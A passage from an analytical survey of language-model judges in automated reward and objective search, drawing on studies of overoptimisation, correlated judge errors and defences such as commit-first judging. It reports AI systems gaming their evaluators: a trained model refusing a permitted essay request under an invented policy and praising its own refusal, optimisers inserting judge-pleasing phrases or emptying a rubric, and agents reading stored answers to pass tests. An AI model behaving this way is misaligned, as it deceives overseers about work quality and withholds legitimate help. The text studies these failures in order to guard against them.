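In some of these systems, the description guides the next revision. *VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues, 2025) can use either a person's comments or a video model's account of what the robot did. In *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025), a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, reports on task completion and types of failure, and another model uses the report to rewrite the reward.

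The system in *ROOT* (2026) also uses a model to make the final choice. After each training run, a video model compares recordings from several angles to the requested behaviour and describes what is still missing. When the budget runs out, the system compares these descriptions and returns the controller that seems to match the request best. The training record still includes numerical measurements, but the final choice depends on the descriptions.

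Other systems have a model write the scoring code. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) compares its method with a small version of Eureka built around GPT-6 Astra. In this version, the model creates the simulated task and its evaluator instead of taking them from a benchmark, then improves the reward over two rounds.

Cardenoso and Caarls tested model-written scoring code against human measures. Their system, LEARN-Opt, has a language model write three scoring programs after the first batch of training runs. Each program ranks the candidates and votes for the top one, and the same three programs are used in every later round. They ran ten searches per task with the small GPT-4.1 nano and measured the final controllers with their own formulas, which LEARN-Opt had no access to. They also ran a version that selected candidates with the human formulas,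 as Eureka does. The table gives averages over the ten searches, using new random seeds for training.

| Task and human measure | Eureka | LEARN-Opt, model-written scores | LEARN-Opt, human formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, speed (higher is better) | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed (higher is better) | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of time open (higher is better) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
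| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CartPole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |

In LEARN-Opt, human formulas gave better averages than model-written scores on four of the five tasks, with large gains for the ant and the quadcopter. Results varied a lot between searches, so the smaller differences mean little. The model-written scores were still good enough to compete with Eureka, which is an achievement for a system that received only text descriptions.

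Cardenoso and Caarls base their main claim, that LEARN-Opt matches or beats Eureka, on the best of the ten searches, which they identified using the human formulas. Someone without such a formula would need another way to choose among the ten. Success is also easy to measure in all five tasks, because the comparison with the model's scores required a measure of success. For behaviour that is hard to put into a formula, people would have to provide the comparison.

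Checking an automated evaluator against human labels need not take people much time. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent had to build a visual check for whether a robot had fastened a zip tie. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, labelled them, and set targets for the check's accuracy and speed. The agent could study its mistakes on these recordings, but it could not train on them or change how the software calculated accuracy. Because the agent revised its check after seeing those mistakes, the recordings were not strictly a held-out test. People could create one by recording and labelling a second set that the agent never saw, which would take a few more minutes.

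## Whether a judge removes the fixed target

A search that uses a language-model judge still has a fixed target, because the judge's weights, prompt and rubric (its written marking instructions) normally stay the same during a run. Together they determine the score of anything the search produces. People can describe the goal in ordinary words, but the search keeps whatever scores well, which depends on how the judge applies those words. People therefore can't read a judge's target directly, as they can in Eureka's cabinet task, where the target is an opening of more than 0.39.

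A judge's scores often vary from one grading to the next, but this doesn't change the argument. Write the score of an output as

$$S = V + B + N$$

where $V$ is the score that the people who wrote the description would give after careful thought, $B$ is the judge's systematic error on that output, and $N$ is random variation that averages out to zero. A search that grades each output many times selects for the highest $V+B$, which is as fixed as any formula.

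### How well the premises hold

The judge is not always fixed. A company that hosts a model can update it in the middle of a run, which changes the target for reasons unrelated to the search. In a tournament like Co-Scientist's, a hypothesis can lose rating points because a better one enters, though the rules for comparing them stay the same. The clearest exception is self-play, where one model writes answers and judges them, so training on its own judgments can also change how it judges. The search can then change its own target, but not necessarily towards what people want.

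If the judge is weak, the search may also fail to select for the judge's preferences. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) checks a judge's choices among successive attempts to transcribe a table against an exact score based on the correct table. Further attempts included better transcriptions, but the judge failed to pick them out. A search guided by such a judge has no consistent direction, so it is no better than a search with a fixed target.

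A judge is harder to inspect than a formula, even though its rubric is plain text, because changes outside the rubric can affect its scores. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tried six versions of the prompt for a judge that rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5. Four attempts to improve the instructions barely changed how often the judge matched the reference ratings. Keeping the same rubric but asking for the explanation before the score instead of after it raised the number of matches from 23 to 28.

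### Three meanings of "loosen"

A judge lets a search score more kinds of output, which may be what people mean when they say it loosens the target. MADE, for example, ran with no objective scoring program.

They may also mean that the target can change during the search, which an ordinary judge doesn't make possible. If a humanoid runs badly in a new way, the judge may give it a low score, but the judge's weights and instructions are the same as they were at the start.

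Finally, they may mean that the score stays faithful, so that people would still prefer the outputs the judge scores higher, however long the search continues. This depends on $B$. A judge can let a search score a wider range of outputs, but its scores can still become less faithful with every round if the search keeps finding outputs that the judge overrates.

### Why repeatable scores can be wrong

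In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Even at the setting that makes their output most repeatable, the models gave answers that differed from the majority vote 28% to 36% of the time.

Averaging over several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On Kohli's dataset, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. The panel's majority vote was about as accurate as its best member on this dataset and less accurate on two others. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the errors may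 be defensible readings, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, a panel of $J$ judges is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

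People also cannot detect a shared error by comparing the judges with one another, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose every judge gives an extra point to answers with a confident tone. The scores would be the same whether confidence makes those answers a point better or all the judges overrate it by a point, so only evidence from outside the panel can show which is true.

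They also calculate how much selection can inflate a score. If $v$ measures the spread of the panel's average error, then the winner among $K$ candidates is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, leaving aside any error that affects all candidates equally. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this limit by only about 41%. But when a search learns from earlier scores, the limit holds only if the errors on later candidates remain equally well behaved. A search that finds a loophole and keeps producing candidates that use it breaks this condition.

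In a test on school mathematics, averaging the scores of five judges instead of using one raised the share of correct answers selected by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overrating. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly selected better answers than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

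### What happens as the search continues

Most controlled studies of judges under optimisation train models or select answers rather than search for rewards or losses. But the judge has the same role, and these studies can compare its scores with an independent measure.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics questions and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on its own verdicts. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge passed had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge's pass rate did not rise in this way when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the increase.

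Other models that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, the model that wrote the answers | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Three judges from different families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

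Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has less room to exploit its judge. When the model could reason first and got about 84% of the questions right, the gap was only about nine points. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose without a gain in accuracy in only three of five training runs.

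Another of Zhou's experiments is closer to an evolutionary search because it involved selection without training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the share it judged correct was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When it chose the one it judged best out of 16, the gap was 59 points. Of the chosen programs, 29% passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 27% of single attempts that did.

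Open-ended writing has no hidden tests, so researchers often use a larger model as a "gold" judge whose scores stand in for the truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained other models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. When the smaller judges gave a score straight away, most of the models trained against them eventually received a 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores for them fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and detailed rubrics written by the gold judge did not prevent it.

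Using judges that reasoned before scoring raised the gold judge's scores as well, but the group found when reading the answers that this had not solved the problem. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, one trained model refused, invented a policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its refusal. The same strategy appeared throughout the 100 answers the group inspected. The gold judge's prompt already contained a rule against manipulative answers, and adding rules aimed at this pattern did not help. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A second language model is therefore a poor substitute for a held-out test, even if the search never used it.

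The same caution applies to Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, whose gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on short stories. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, direct judges led to higher peak scores in seven of eight comparisons. From the peak to the end of training, the models lost 60 Elo points on average with direct judges and 130 with reasoning judges. Models with high scores could also have obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-scoring model trained with a direct judge had the same opening line.

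In both studies, the more successful judges worked the same way as the gold judge, which reasoned before answering in Liu's study and answered directly in Raychev's. They may have done well partly because they shared its preferences. Raychev and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. When they had another large model compare stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those by writers trained with direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Their results are still a reason not to choose a judge only by its agreement with labels on existing outputs.

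Optimisation against a learned score can also be quite predictable. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on feedback from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the outcome closely followed a simple process of choosing among independent normal draws with noisy comparisons. This process is much like the earlier calculation for a partly correct score, but it doesn't cover strategies like the one Liu's models discovered, where one trick works on almost every question.

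### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that one defence worked, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the candidate's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the answer and reject if unsure. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, but it rarely used that ability when shown a plausible answer.

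*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tests this defence in a small search for programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four short Python tasks, eight per round for 12 rounds, and the best two from each round were the basis for the next. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, set up as a widely used evaluation package's documentation recommends. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. Two tasks produced no such failures because Sonnet solved them from the start. The table shows results for the other two tasks, with two runs in each condition.

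| Task | High-scoring failures with the standard judge | With a judge that answers first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging overlapping number ranges | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

In the first task, the winning program merged ranges that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and no visible test covered this case. The judge found the faulty line, accurately described what it did, and gave that behavior as a reason for a perfect score. Anyone who knew the right answer could have spotted the mistake from this explanation.

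In the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations. One run ended with an average score of 0.99, but the programs passed only two thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution. Gozel concludes that having the judge answer first replaces one target with another, the judge's own answer. This task had only three hidden tests, so few scores were possible and the exact match is less striking.

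The evidence has other weaknesses. Before the runs, Gozel set a rule for which tasks to include, and all four tasks failed it, one because it was too easy and three because their hidden tests were too coarse. Gozel calls the rule a design error and reports every task anyway. Two hidden tests also checked for things the instructions did not ask for, though neither affected the counts. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the data needed to recheck the results.

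The failures in the range-merging task appeared in the first round, so they are better evidence of a mistake shared by two Claude models than of a search gradually finding ways to fool its judge. In a separate check, Opus solved this task in only one of three attempts, so its success when answering first may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and as a standard judge it let through only four high-scoring failures.

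The bigger difficulty in a search for objectives is that the judge needs an answer to commit to, and a goal such as graceful running has no single correct reward. Even where the judge can write a solution, a better candidate might not match it, so the defence could reject the discoveries that the search is meant to find.

### Judges that are revised

A system could instead revise its judge as it learns. Over several months, Wahi ran loops of this kind and others that improved the prompts of working agents. In an early prototype, one model rewrote the instructions for a judge that rated code, and the system kept the version whose ratings were closest to the reference ratings.

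One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any of the expected ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's erratic 4s and 5s. The system promoted the empty rubric, and a person discovered the problem during an audit. Because this loop was optimizing the judge, the fixed target was the error calculation, including the default rating of 3, which nobody had thought of as part of it.

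In another loop, an optimiser revised an agent that explained defects in documents. It added phrases that the judge of these explanations rewarded, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Optimising against human labels can fail too. After a software error reversed some of the reviewers' decisions, an optimiser deleted correct tax rules from an agent's instructions in order to match the reversed decisions.

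These are one author's reports about one family of models, based on single runs, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to their ratings rated the other 39. Wahi says the only reliable gain came from putting the explanation first, but that produced just three more matches than the original prompt. Wahi also counts the placeholder among 13 changes that automatic gates rejected or reversed, but says elsewhere in the report that only a human audit caught it. The incidents show ways such loops can fail, but not how often they do.

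### Systems that write their own tasks

AC/DC (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*) goes further by changing the tests during the search. It evolves a population of small language models, mostly by merging the weights of existing ones. At regular intervals, a larger model called the scientist writes new tasks, each with an answer and a scoring program. The scientist makes tasks harder if many small models pass them and easier if few do.

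A model's score in AC/DC therefore depends on which tasks exist at the time. The changing tasks also improved coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. On outside benchmarks, groups of eight models covered 3.62% more questions than groups evolved on a fixed set of synthetic tasks. Their average advantage over eight attempts by a single model was 2.04% in coverage, but only 1.05% when the system had to pick one of the eight answers.

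The rules for changing the tests stay the same. The researchers' code determines when a task is too hard or too easy and removes any task that no model can solve. A language-model judge decides whether a proposed task is new enough, and another check removes models that write gibberish. The scientist model also never changes, which Dai and colleagues list as a limitation. Three expert reviewers assessed 47 of the tasks for them, rating 97.8% as correct and 68.9% as unlike standard benchmarks, but only 37.8% as creative.

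### What decides that a revision is better

When a system revises its evaluator by a fixed rule, that rule replaces the evaluator as the fixed target. In Wahi's prototype, the target was the error against the reference ratings, and in AC/DC it is the set of rules for accepting tasks. The system could revise the rule too, but it would then need a reason to prefer the new version, which raises the same question of whether that reason is fixed.

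In practice, this chain is short. It may end with human labels, like the engineers' ratings of 15 directories, or with an experiment, like the laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's drugs. Otherwise it ends with a model's preference that nobody has checked. Wahi's ratings for the other 39 directories fall in between, because people checked the model on a small sample and trusted it on the rest. A judge can't replace much human labelling when it is no more capable than the model it grades. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that correcting such a judge's bias can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

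Evolution in nature suggests a possible objection, because species change one another's environments and no top-level evaluator decides which standard of fitness is better. Dai and colleagues take this as inspiration for open-ended search. An artificial system could also let its tests change through competition or chance, without any rule for what counts as an improvement. It would then have no fixed target, but there would also be no basis for saying that its latest objective was better than its first. People who wanted a particular result would have to choose among whatever it produced.

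### Making the fixed target a better one

A defender of judges can accept this argument and reply that a fixed target is acceptable if it is good enough. A strong judge may recognise aims that nobody wrote down, as in the duck-walk example, which is an advantage over a hand-written formula. However, those aims come from the judge's training, and users learn what they are only by testing the judge. Larger judges generally trained better story writers in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, even when the judge was bigger than the writer, but a more capable model isn't always the better judge, as with Opus and Haiku in the range-merging task.

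People can also correct a judge when it goes wrong, much as AlphaEvolve's users revise their scoring code between runs. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), developers gave a judge 20 human-graded answers as examples. Its agreement with people on ten other answers rose from 0.80 to 0.86, and a bias in its completeness scores shrank by a third.

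Correction works better when people grade what the latest round of optimisation has produced. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, estimated the benefit of retraining a reward model on fresh feedback. Splitting the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds should improve the final true score by

$$\beta\,d\log k$$

where $d$ measures how far training moves the model and $\beta$ is a constant fitted to experiments. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so every further round helps less than the one before. Retraining doesn't remove the part of the error that comes simply from selecting on a noisy score.

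Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining. Reward models that learned from the labels of all previous rounds did best. For most methods, gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. A larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people, so the corrections were perfectly consistent. The experiment supports the claim that people can keep a judge's target closer to what they want as long as they keep supplying new judgements.

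Mechanical checks can limit the damage from a judge's mistakes. In Wahi's later system, a failed mechanical check always overrides a model's approval. Wahi chose this design partly because agents with access to files had found stored answers and passed all 47 cases of a contract test. In a sealed environment, they passed 68.1%. One of the 47 cases had a faulty reference answer that no honest agent would give, so the perfect score was a sign of cheating. Wahi now plants such cases in tests.

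Rerunning the tests after each change provides another check. In Wahi's loops, six changes passed the mechanical checks and were approved by a model but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, so the system reversed them. These checks catch only the faults that someone has found a way to measure. All the faulty range-merging programs in Gozel's search passed every visible test. For graceful running, a program could reject any humanoid that falls over or moves backwards, but the judge would still decide which of the others was graceful.
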